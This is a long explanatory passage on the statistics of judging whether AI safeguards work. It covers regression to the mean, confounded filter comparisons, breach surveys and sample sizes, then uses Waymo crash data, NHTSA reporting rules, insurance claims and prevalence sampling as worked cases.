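If 100 companies each have a true average of 10 incidents a year, their yearly counts will differ only by luck, and the ten with the highest counts in any one year will average about 16. If a regulator orders those ten to adopt a safety programme, their average will fall by 37% the next year, to about 10, even if the programme does nothing.

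The simplest remedy is to use several earlier years as the baseline instead of the bad one. Better still, the regulator could pick five of the ten worst companies at random and start the programme with those five. Without the programme, all ten would tend to improve by the same amount, so any extra improvement among the five would be due to the programme or to chance.

Keystone was less exposed to this error because it invited every Michigan hospital with an adult intensive care unit, not just those with a bad record. An AI law passed after a widely reported run of suicides linked to chatbots is much more exposed.

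Another problem, which hospitals mostly don't have, is that AI developers often replace the whole product on the day they add a safeguard. Suppose a company releases a new model and a new filter together, and harmful replies fall from 60 to 24 per million conversations.

| Harmful replies per million conversations | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 40 |
| New model | 30 | 24 |

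The new model alone would have halved the rate of harmful replies, and the filter prevented a fifth of those that remained. Together they produced the 60% fall that the company might credit to the filter alone. The filter prevented a third of harmful replies on the old model, so its effect may change again with the next upgrade.

The company saw figures only for the old model without the filter and the new model with it. It could get a third figure by adding the filter to the old model a month before the upgrade, or by releasing the new model without the filter to a random group of users. A comparison with rival companies would help less, because they upgrade their models too, and on different dates.

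### What IBM knew about companies without AI breaches

Businesses often hear that good governance prevents AI incidents. Checking this requires information about organisations that had no incidents, which surveys seldom provide.

IBM (2025) announced a widely repeated finding from an annual study of data breaches: 13% of the organisations studied had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no AI access controls (restrictions on who can use a model). If 97% of the other organisations also had no controls, the lack of controls would not explain who was breached.

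The next year's study, which covered 602 organisations, gives more detail. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked "proper AI access controls", while 40% of all the organisations had access controls on AI models and data. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) puts the share with an AI breach at 21%. From these figures we can estimate how many organisations were in each category.

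| | AI breach | No AI breach reported | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| No AI access controls | 116 | 245 | 32% |

On these figures, organisations with access controls were 87% less likely to have an AI breach. This is a far better argument for access controls than the 97% figure was, and it would be surprising if the controls didn't help at all. But a difference this large is hard to believe, for two reasons.

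First, the wording differs. An organisation that has just had its AI system breached may well decide that its controls weren't "proper", even if it would have said yes when asked whether it had any. A few dozen such answers would account for much of the gap.

The second is that IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) describes a study that includes only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind. Leaving out organisations that avoided every breach can make a useless practice appear to work. Suppose access controls have no effect, and 200 of every 10,000 organisations have an AI breach with or without them. Suppose also that organisations with controls tend to be large firms that attract more attacks of other kinds, so 2,000 of every 10,000 have some other breach, compared with 1,000 of every 10,000 without controls. If no organisation has both kinds of breach,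 a study of breached organisations will find AI breaches at 9% of those with controls (200 of 2,200) and 17% of those without (200 of 1,200), so the controls will appear to cut AI breaches almost in half. If organisations with controls had fewer breaches of other kinds, the controls would look harmful instead.

ComplexDiscovery adds that the sample was not random, that the organisations described their own governance, and that each year's study uses a different set of organisations. It also notes that IBM sells the kinds of security product that the findings favour. IBM does not claim that its study establishes causes, although a reader who sees only the headline figure could reasonably think it does.

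Surveys by consultancies have similar gaps. EY says that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees see "far fewer risks". Monitoring should uncover more incidents, so finding fewer would be modest evidence that these practices work. But nearly every company in EY's survey had lost money to AI incidents, leaving hardly any incident-free companies for comparison. Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era* surveyed 1,500 executives and classed less than 2% of companies as leaders in responsible AI. If each executive came from a different company, that is fewer than 30 leaders, too few to reliably compare how often they have incidents.

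### How many incidents are enough

Even if the comparison is fair and the recording hasn't changed, the fall in the count could still be luck. When incidents happen independently, a count typically varies by about its square root, so a company that expects 100 incidents a year will often get 90 or 110, and one that expects 9 will often get 6 or 12.

The number of incidents needed to detect a fall depends mostly on how large the fall is. Let r be the later rate divided by the earlier one. If exposure is the same in both periods, then:

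incidents needed in the first period = 7.85 × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)²

The 7.85 assumes the customary 5% risk of declaring a change when nothing has changed and the customary 80% chance of detecting a real change, which statisticians call 80% power.

| True fall in the rate | Incidents needed before | Incidents expected after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,492 | 1,343 |
| 20% | 354 | 283 |
| 30% | 149 | 104 |
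| 50% | 48 | 24 |

Few AI incident records contain enough incidents for any row but the last. The AI Incident Database, for instance, held 75 self-driving car incidents from more than ten years. Even if a safeguard had come into use after exactly half the driving, it would have had to cut incidents by about half to have an 80% chance of being detected.

If the safeguard had cut incidents by 20%, the comparison would have had only about a 13% chance of detecting it. A detection would also have overstated the effect. To be statistically significant, the 75 incidents would have to split at least as unevenly as 47 before and 28 after, which looks like a 40% fall. So when companies publish only their significant results from small samples, the published effects will tend to be far too large.

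A safeguard may have worked even if the fall in incidents is not statistically significant. If a company has 12 incidents before adopting a safeguard and 9 after, its rate seems to have dropped by 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of nearly 80%. The company should publish that interval, because it could report "no significant change" whether the safeguard does nothing or works very well.

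A comparison group corrects for the trend but adds noise. In the example where rates fell from 8.0 to 4.0 and from 7.0 to 4.2, about 70 incidents would be enough to detect the 50% fall. Detecting the 17% fall that the safeguard achieved would take about 4,100 incidents across both groups and both periods, if the groups were of similar size. If companies were randomly assigned to get the safeguard or not, and there were enough of them to balance out other differences, we could compare the two groups afterwards without using the baseline, and about 950 incidents would be enough.

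Srivastava and Sah want to use incident databases to find out whether systems with more automation cause more harm. They aim for over 500 incidents, including at least 75 that involve systems with little automation. They calculate that this would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference, but most safeguards will have much smaller effects than that.

### When the count is zero

A company may report that its safeguard passed 1,000 test conversations without one harmful reply. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. In general, if no events occur in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about 3/n.

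The rule finds the rate p above which a run of n clean trials would be unlikely. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. With n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3%. If ten million users a year have the kind of conversation the company tested, its perfect score is consistent with up to 30,000 harmful replies a year.

The same arithmetic applies to rare disasters. If an AI system had caused one serious accident a year on average, it would have about a 37% chance of going a year without one even with no safeguard, and a 5% chance of going three years. A law against catastrophic harms could therefore work perfectly for a long time before incident counts showed any effect, and a useless law could be followed by just as long a period without accidents.

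The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand slightly reworded versions of one question are not independent, so they provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a thousand trials' worth.

### When one fault causes many incidents

The sample-size arithmetic assumes that incidents are independent, but AI incidents often aren't. A faulty update can give the same bad advice to thousands of people overnight, because they all use the same model.

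Suppose a company's incidents fall from 60 to 30 after it adopts a safeguard. If the incidents were independent, a fall that large would happen by chance about once in 600 times. But if each underlying fault produced five incidents, the company went from 12 faults to 6, which would happen by chance about once in six times.

Clustering inflates the variance of the incident count even more when some faults cause many more incidents than others. We can estimate the inflation by squaring the number of incidents from each fault, adding the squares, and dividing by the total number of incidents. If nine faults cause one incident each and a tenth causes 91, the result is 8,290 ÷ 100, or about 83, so the 100 incidents give us little more information about the rate than a single independent incident would.

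I would publish counts of both incidents and faults, and calculate the margin of error from the number of faults. Counting only faults would give a fault that hurts 91 people the same weight as one that hurts a single person, and would miss the benefit of safeguards that limit the damage. For example, a company that releases updates to 1% of users first may have just as many faults as before while harming far fewer people.

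### Injury rates that were mostly luck

People ignore these limits in workplace safety. American companies commonly judge their safety by the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Clients use this rate to choose contractors, and managers may get bonuses for lowering it.

In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2021), Matthew Hallowell and colleagues analyzed 17 years of injury records and found that 96% to 98% of the variation in the rate of recordable injuries was random. They also found no clear link between a company's rate and its deaths, so the frequent minor injuries were not a good guide to the rare fatal ones.

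A firm with 100 employees and a true rate of 1 injury a year will have no injuries in 37% of years and at least two in 26%, without any change in safety. A manager could receive a bonus one year and a reprimand the next for the same work. The finding means that small firms' annual injury rates mostly measure luck, even when nobody suppresses reports. Chance should matter less for very large employers and over longer periods, so injury rates may still be useful in those cases.

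An AI company with half a dozen recorded incidents a year has the same problem as the small firm. Rankings of such companies would change every year by chance, and journalists would offer explanations for the changes.

### Experiments that developers could run

AI developers can run better experiments than hospitals can. A company with a popular chatbot can turn on a safeguard for a random half of its users. Both halves then use the same model in the same month, see the same news, and complain through the same form, so any trend in incidents and most changes in recording affect them equally.

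The experiment still needs enough incidents. If the company normally records 20 harmful replies per million conversations, it will need about 18 million conversations in each half to have a good chance of detecting a 20% fall. The largest chatbot companies can easily reach that number, but a start-up with 50,000 users probably can't.

The company should assign users, not individual conversations, because a person may mention suicidal thoughts in one conversation and return to them in another. If it sells to businesses, it may have to assign whole customers at once. This makes the experiment less precise, since conversations at the same business tend to be alike. The number of conversations needed rises by a factor of:

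1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of conversations per customer and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical. With 1,000 conversations per customer and a ρ of just 0.01, the company needs 11 times as many conversations.

Withholding a safeguard from half the users is wrong if there is already good evidence that the safeguard prevents deaths. Often, though, nobody knows whether a new filter helps, and it may do harm by refusing people who need support. The hospital trial was a reasonable compromise, since every hospital got the programme and the second group waited only seven months.

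A staggered rollout does the same thing in more steps. A company could introduce the safeguard in one group of countries each month, in random order. (Matching Michigan mostly grouped its units by region, and put those that couldn't join earlier in the last group.) Reporting should start everywhere before the first step, and any new model should reach all the countries on the same day. If the safeguard works, incidents should fall in each group after that group starts using it.

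A company that has already given the safeguard to everyone can still compare the targeted harm with one that the safeguard shouldn't affect, as England did with infections from outside intensive care. Suppose a company adds a self-harm filter, and recorded self-harm incidents fall from 120 to 60 (50%) while incidents of wrong drug doses fall from 200 to 110 (45%). A 45% fall would have left 66 self-harm incidents, so the filter seems to have reduced them by only about 9%. Most of the fall must have come from something that affected both harms, such as a better model or fewer users bothering to complain. This comparison works only if people report both harms in the same way and the filter doesn't also catch bad advice about doses.

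### Comparisons that lawmakers could build in

Governments rarely assign laws at random, but researchers can sometimes compare places that adopt a law at different dates. Srivastava and Sah suggest doing this with requirements for human oversight of AI. This could work for rules about how local employers or hospitals use AI, because employers in different states can follow different rules. It would work badly for rules about how companies build their models. If California forces a developer to make its chatbot safer, the developer will probably release the same chatbot in Texas, and comparing the two states will show no effect even if the law worked.

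They also suggest using legal thresholds. Suppose a law requires a person to review every automated loan decision above €50,000. Loans of €49,000 and €51,000 should be similar in other ways, so a sudden drop in wrongful refusals just above the threshold would be good evidence that human review helps. Researchers would have to check that lenders weren't offering €49,000 loans to avoid the rule. They would also need to know the number of loans of each size, not just the number of complaints.

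The EU AI Act's tiers of oversight are a poor example of such a threshold, though Srivastava and Sah offer them as one. The Act mostly classifies systems by what people use them for, so a hiring tool just above the line has no otherwise identical counterpart just below it. The Act's staggered dates don't provide a much better comparison. Its main rules will cover hiring software eight months before they cover medical devices, but there is little reason to expect harms from the two to follow the same trend.

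Inspections are more promising. A regulator that can inspect only 50 of 200 companies in the first year could choose the 50 by lottery, then compare harm at those companies with harm at the other 150 before inspecting the rest. The lottery would cost almost nothing, but the regulator would have to hold it before the first inspection.

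## Self-driving cars as the best-measured case

Self-driving cars come closer than any other use of AI to meeting the conditions for a reliable incident rate. A crash is easier to define than a harmful reply, the cars log their own miles, and American rules require companies to report crashes. Human drivers are a natural comparison group because they use the same streets and police have recorded their crashes for decades. Santoro calls this the one area of AI where finding a denominator is largely not a problem.

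In practice that holds only for Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Federal rules require companies to report their crashes but not their miles. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage and other companies do not, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a research summary from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

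### The reporting rules and how they changed

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars in the state to report any crash that causes an injury or any amount of property damage. Abraham and colleagues used those reports to check the news-based records.

The national rule is *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. It covers both self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steer and brake but need the driver's constant attention. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

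NHTSA has amended the order three times. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that the first amendment, in August 2021, changed nothing of substance. Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023), a summary for companies, describes the second, which introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed which crashes count.

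| Type of crash | From June 2021 | From 15 May 2023 | From 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag or tow-away only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days, but tow-aways no longer count for driver assistance |
| Other crashes of self-driving cars | Monthly, for any injury or damage | Monthly, for any injury or damage | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the self-driving car hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

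Since June 2025, a company has not had to report a crash in which another driver bumped into its robotaxi and did $800 of damage. Suppose 70 of the 200 crashes a company reported in the year before the change were of that kind. If its cars drive exactly as before, its count will fall by 35%, and a new braking system introduced that summer will appear to have caused the drop. A share that large is plausible. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

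Recounting the earlier year under the new rule is difficult because the old reports often describe only "minor damage". In comments to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) complained that the phrase sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield. A more reliable approach is to compare only crashes that every version of the order covers, such as those in which an airbag deployed.

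The numbers of database entries before and after the third amendment, in 2025, are also not directly comparable, because the amendment ended most of the duplication. From July 2021 to December 2024, 1,692 entries described only 977 separate incidents, because companies filed updates and two companies often reported the same crash. NHTSA also changed its charts to sort crashes by the system that was switched on instead of the system the car was equipped with.

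These changes make sense for NHTSA's purpose, which is to find defects, but someone who wanted a stable rate would have made different choices. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026) says that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion.

### Building a human benchmark

The most recent comparison in a scientific journal comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers estimated how often people would have crashed on the same roads in four steps.

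1. Collect police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. Count the vehicles that crashed, not the crashes.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each area where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense districts.
4. For injury crashes, add the ones that people never reported to the police. A national estimate puts these at 32% of the total, so the recorded rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

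The second step matters because a typical police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison for its rate is with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make an equally safe robotaxi look twice as dangerous.

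Waymo's cars had significantly lower rates than human drivers of injury crashes, crashes in which an airbag deployed, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or death. Collisions between vehicles at intersections accounted for the largest reduction in the number of crashes. For these collisions, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 0.04 times the human rate (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13), and its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment was 0.09 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.24). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

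Waymo has since applied the same methods to more miles, but the journal reviewed only the earlier figures. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates, and the intervals leave out uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
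|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". For injury crashes, the figure is between five and six times. Only the last row of the table supports the claim, and it is based on three crashes. Waymo uses police reports to classify these crashes and marks a crash as unknown until the report arrives. If three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

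Without the correction for unreported human crashes, the fall in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. But the airbag comparison uses no such correction and also shows a fall of 82%, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the correction.

The choice of location matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo were compared with a single national rate, its results would depend on where it expanded. For its combined figure, Waymo weights each city's human rate by the miles its cars drove there. This accounts for shifts in driving between cities, though not necessarily within them.

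### Insurance claims

All of those figures depend on crashes Waymo reported. Insurance claims are a useful check because the people who file them are usually other drivers or injured pedestrians, who have no reason to protect Waymo's record.

The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims. By the rule for zero counts, the true rate could still have been as high as about 0.8 injury claims per million miles. The second study covered 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that property damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily injury claims 92% less frequent.

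Waymo's advantage in this study does not come mainly from having new cars. The reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with people driving recent models.

Liability claims are a narrower measure than crashes because people tend to claim against whoever they think was at fault. A speeding driver who hits a robotaxi, for example, may have no claim to make. The results are therefore evidence that Waymo's cars seldom cause harm that someone can seek compensation for, but not that they are in 92% fewer injury crashes. Waymo was also a partner in the research, although it did not choose which claims people filed.

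### What an outside group found

The best independent analysis is *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). To make crash reports from companies comparable with police reports about human drivers, the researchers read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on the door. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the disputed cases.

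They first removed about a quarter of the 977 incidents, those that happened off public roads, with a person driving, or without a real crash. One was a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Of the remaining 736 crashes, only 22% seemed serious enough to report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%, allowing for chance alone. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

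The results by city are less uniform. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, its best result of the three large markets. The two comparisons cover different outcomes and years, but the benchmark probably explains part of the gap. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area and did not adjust for the fact that Waymo's cars drove mostly in districts where crashes are common.

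In their study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. That fits Waymo's figures, in which rear-end collisions fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

Those are also the crashes that the new federal rule covers least well. As worded, the third amendment no longer requires operators to report every crash with an alleged injury, although Waymo says they must. If somebody drives into the back of a robotaxi, does less than $1,000 of damage and complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the company need not file a report. Waymo may report such crashes anyway, but if it stopped, its reported injury rate would fall without any change in its driving.

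### Objections and replies

Critics often object that Waymo assesses itself. In The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee agrees that outsiders should do more of the analysis but says there is no obvious crash data that Waymo should release but hasn't. Anyone can download its mileage data and match its crashes to the federal reports. The IIHS study has since weakened the critics' objection, although it too relied on Waymo's mileage data and crash descriptions.

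A harder objection is that the average human driver is a composite that includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver learns less from these figures than they might think. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) makes a closer comparison. In San Francisco, human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes of any severity per million miles, and Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles by then, so its true rate could easily have been half that of the Uber drivers or 50% above it.

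Waymo replies that nobody publishes crash and mileage data for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a range of outcomes, and that the average driver is the right benchmark for measuring how its service changes road safety. That is reasonable, but Uber and similar companies presumably have the data needed to compare Waymo with ride-hail drivers, and a regulator could ask for it.

Some crashes are missing from the comparison. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars hit each other while avoiding it, the federal order requires a report when somebody alleges that the robotaxi contributed. Waymo leaves such crashes out of its published rates because police records don't count vehicles that made no contact. The exclusion applies equally to robotaxis and human drivers, but it would hide a danger if robotaxis caused such crashes more often. Publishing a separate count of them would help reveal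 any difference.

Sceptics also say that an empty robotaxi has nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo accepts that this explains part of the fall in injuries, but points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell just as much.

The last objection is that safer cars could still lead to more deaths if they make people travel more. Waymo answers that its service would have to increase total driving by over 80%, but this understates its case. If its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. The calculation is less favourable if passengers would otherwise have taken a train.

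Researchers have tried to settle many of these choices in advance with the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist. Under the checklist, studies should reconcile differences in how companies and people report crashes, match the roads and places being compared, and use crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. The same increase in miles per crash can prevent different shares of crashes. Going from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million prevents a quarter of crashes, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 prevents half.

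Scanlon, the checklist's first author, also co-wrote Waymo's comparisons, so they unsurprisingly follow it. Outsiders can still use a written standard to object to particular choices, and the same standard would apply to Waymo's competitors if they published their mileage.

### Driver assistance and the wrong miles

Crash rates for driver-assistance systems can mislead even when the miles driven are known. For years, Tesla has published the miles its cars travel per crash with its Autopilot system on, next to a figure for American driving in general. People use such systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so the comparison favors Autopilot.

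If highways have 1 crash per million miles and other roads have 4, and highways make up 90% of assisted miles but only 30% of all miles, a system that has no effect on safety will appear to prevent 58% of crashes. A fair comparison uses assisted and unassisted miles on the same roads, in cars of a similar age.

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, expects about 3,700 initial reports a year on driver-assistance crashes from 43 companies, but it doesn't require them to say how far their customers drove with the system on. A company must report a crash only once it has some notice of it, such as a complaint, a lawsuit or data from the car, so a carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will probably report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call.

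### Deaths and RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper from the research institute RAND, calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The figure follows from the 3/n rule and the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have taken over 12 years to drive that far. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier still cites the paper for the view that side-by-side comparisons won't be enough.

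Distance is no longer an obstacle. Waymo's total distance rose from 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million six months later. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million in July 2026.

But RAND's figure assumes no deaths. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 710 million with three, regardless of who caused the crashes. The evidence on deaths is still thin, although the evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and says it has not yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for cars that have driven mostly on city streets.

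### Which practice deserves the credit

These studies give good reason to believe that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on the streets where they operate. This finding applies only to Waymo's driving system, not to those of other companies. In Chen and Shladover's comparison, driverless cars from Cruise, a now-closed competitor, had about 60 crashes per million miles, roughly four times Waymo's rate. Cruise had driven less than a million miles, but both companies operated in the same city under the same reporting rules, so the rules alone can't explain Waymo's record.

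The studies also don't show which of Waymo's practices made its cars safe. The company expanded one city at a time. Its cars can ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations. Before each software release, it prepares a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use. Replacing a human driver with a Waymo introduces all of these practices at once, along with better sensors and a driver that is never drunk. The low crash rate therefore doesn't show whether the safety case caught dangerous faults or was a formality.

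To separate these practices, we would need crashes and miles for each software release. Waymo publishes one combined record and says that dividing it would leave too few crashes to analyse. Even if Waymo installed an improved release in a random half of its fleet, at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles it would need about 71 million miles in each half to detect a 50% improvement. That would take eight to nine months at the pace of early 2026. Detecting a 20% improvement would take about five years, by which time the software would be long out of date.

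To judge remote assistance, it would be useful to know how often cars request help, how long they wait for it, and how often a crash soon follows. The federal form doesn't even distinguish remote staff who steer a car from those who only give advice. Waymo cites an independent audit which found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practice, but an audit evaluates process and provides little evidence of how many crashes the advice prevents.

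Outsiders could test a safety case by checking its predictions. If Waymo published an expected crash rate before each release, outsiders could later see whether the releases with the lowest expected rates were the safest. To test gradual expansion, they would need to compare companies that grew at different speeds, which requires mileage data from all of them.

Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports. If one type of crash falls faster than the total, its share shrinks. The results agree with Waymo's reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. But the mix would stay the same if a company's crashes of every type doubled.

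In its April 2026 comments, IIHS asked NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location, and to separate remote driving from remote advice. In May, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form.

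## Adding measures that do not depend on reports

Waymo's crash record is easier to believe because insurance claims filed by people outside the company are consistent with it. Most uses of AI have no second source like that, so someone has to create one. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) suggests collecting data on AI incidents automatically, among other reforms. Companies and regulators can also check random samples, survey people, audit safeguards and repeat the same tests on each new model.

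### Checking a random sample

Social media platforms can't rely on users to report every post that breaks the rules, so several estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube takes a random sample of views, has reviewers watch the videos, and uses the share that break the rules as its estimate. Facebook (2019) compared the method to measuring what percentage of the air is a pollutant.

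According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity or sexual activity that broke the rules made up 0.07% to 0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, down from between 0.10% and 0.11% at the end of 2025. For violent and graphic content, the figure rose from between 0.15% and 0.16% to between 0.20% and 0.21%.

The number of items removed is a separate measure from how much harmful content people see. Google's *Transparency Center* reports that YouTube removed over 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025, but viewers could have seen more or fewer harmful videos than before. The invented figures below describe a platform with 10 billion views a year.

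| | First year | Second year, with faster removal | Second year, with looser enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts removed | 1 million | 2 million | 0.5 million |
| Views of rule-breaking posts | 20 million | 10 million | 30 million |
| Prevalence | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With faster removal, the platform takes down twice as many posts but catches them before many people have seen them. Looser enforcement halves the number of takedowns, and users see more of the posts that remain.

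The last column resembles what happened at Facebook in early 2025, when Meta relaxed its automatic enforcement to reduce mistaken removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) shows that the company acted on less content across a range of policies. But the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from between 0.06% and 0.07% to about 0.09%, and the prevalence of bullying also rose slightly. Somebody who counted only removals would have thought Facebook had less harmful content. Meta also halved its mistaken removals in the United States, a benefit that prevalence doesn't measure.

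By mid-2026 the prevalence of violent content was about three times its level at the end of 2024. The explanations Meta gave over that period include more sharing of such content, fewer mistaken removals and events in the news.

Prevalence depends on how reviewers label the sample, so a change in labelling can look like a change in harm. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase" by about half in late 2025 because the company had improved its reviewers' training. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would start using AI to measure prevalence. The later fall in nudity on Facebook could therefore come partly from new labelling, although Meta attributes it to better enforcement. Relabelling old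 samples under the new rules would make the periods comparable again, just as recounting old incidents would.

### A harm in 1 of 1,000 conversations

An AI company can sample conversations in the same way. If it checks 10,000 conversations and finds 10 that contain a harmful reply, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 conversations.

For a rare harm, the number of conversations needed to estimate the rate within a chosen margin is roughly:

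conversations needed = 3.84 ÷ (p × d²)

Here p is the rate of harm and d is the margin of error as a fraction of that rate. For a margin of 20%, the company needs 3.84 ÷ (0.001 × 0.04) = 96,000 conversations. To detect a change, it needs one sample from before the safeguard and another from after. It can work out the sample sizes from the earlier calculation of how many incidents are enough.

| Aim | Conversations to check |
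|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 96,000 |
| Detect a 50% fall | 48,000 before and 48,000 after |
| Detect a 20% fall | 354,000 before and 354,000 after |

People can't read that many conversations at a reasonable cost, but language models can. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, that labels new samples every day for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. Across the policies studied, prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so a company that relied on reports would have missed much of the violating content its users saw.

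When a harm is rare, even a small rate of false alarms causes a large error in the count. Suppose a model checks 100,000 conversations, finds all 100 harmful ones, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That adds about 100 false alarms, so the company reports about 200 harmful conversations instead of 100. If a safeguard halves the number of harmful conversations, the count falls only to about 150, and the safeguard seems to have prevented a quarter of them instead of half.

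Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of harmful cases found − false alarm rate)

In the example, the measured rate after the safeguard is 0.15%, and the formula gives (0.0015 − 0.001) ÷ (1 − 0.001), or the correct 0.05%. But to use the formula, the company has to know the false alarm rate very precisely. It is simpler to have people read the 200 flagged conversations and throw out the false alarms. This review doesn't recover harmful conversations that the model missed, but if the model misses 10% of them, the estimate is only 10% too low.

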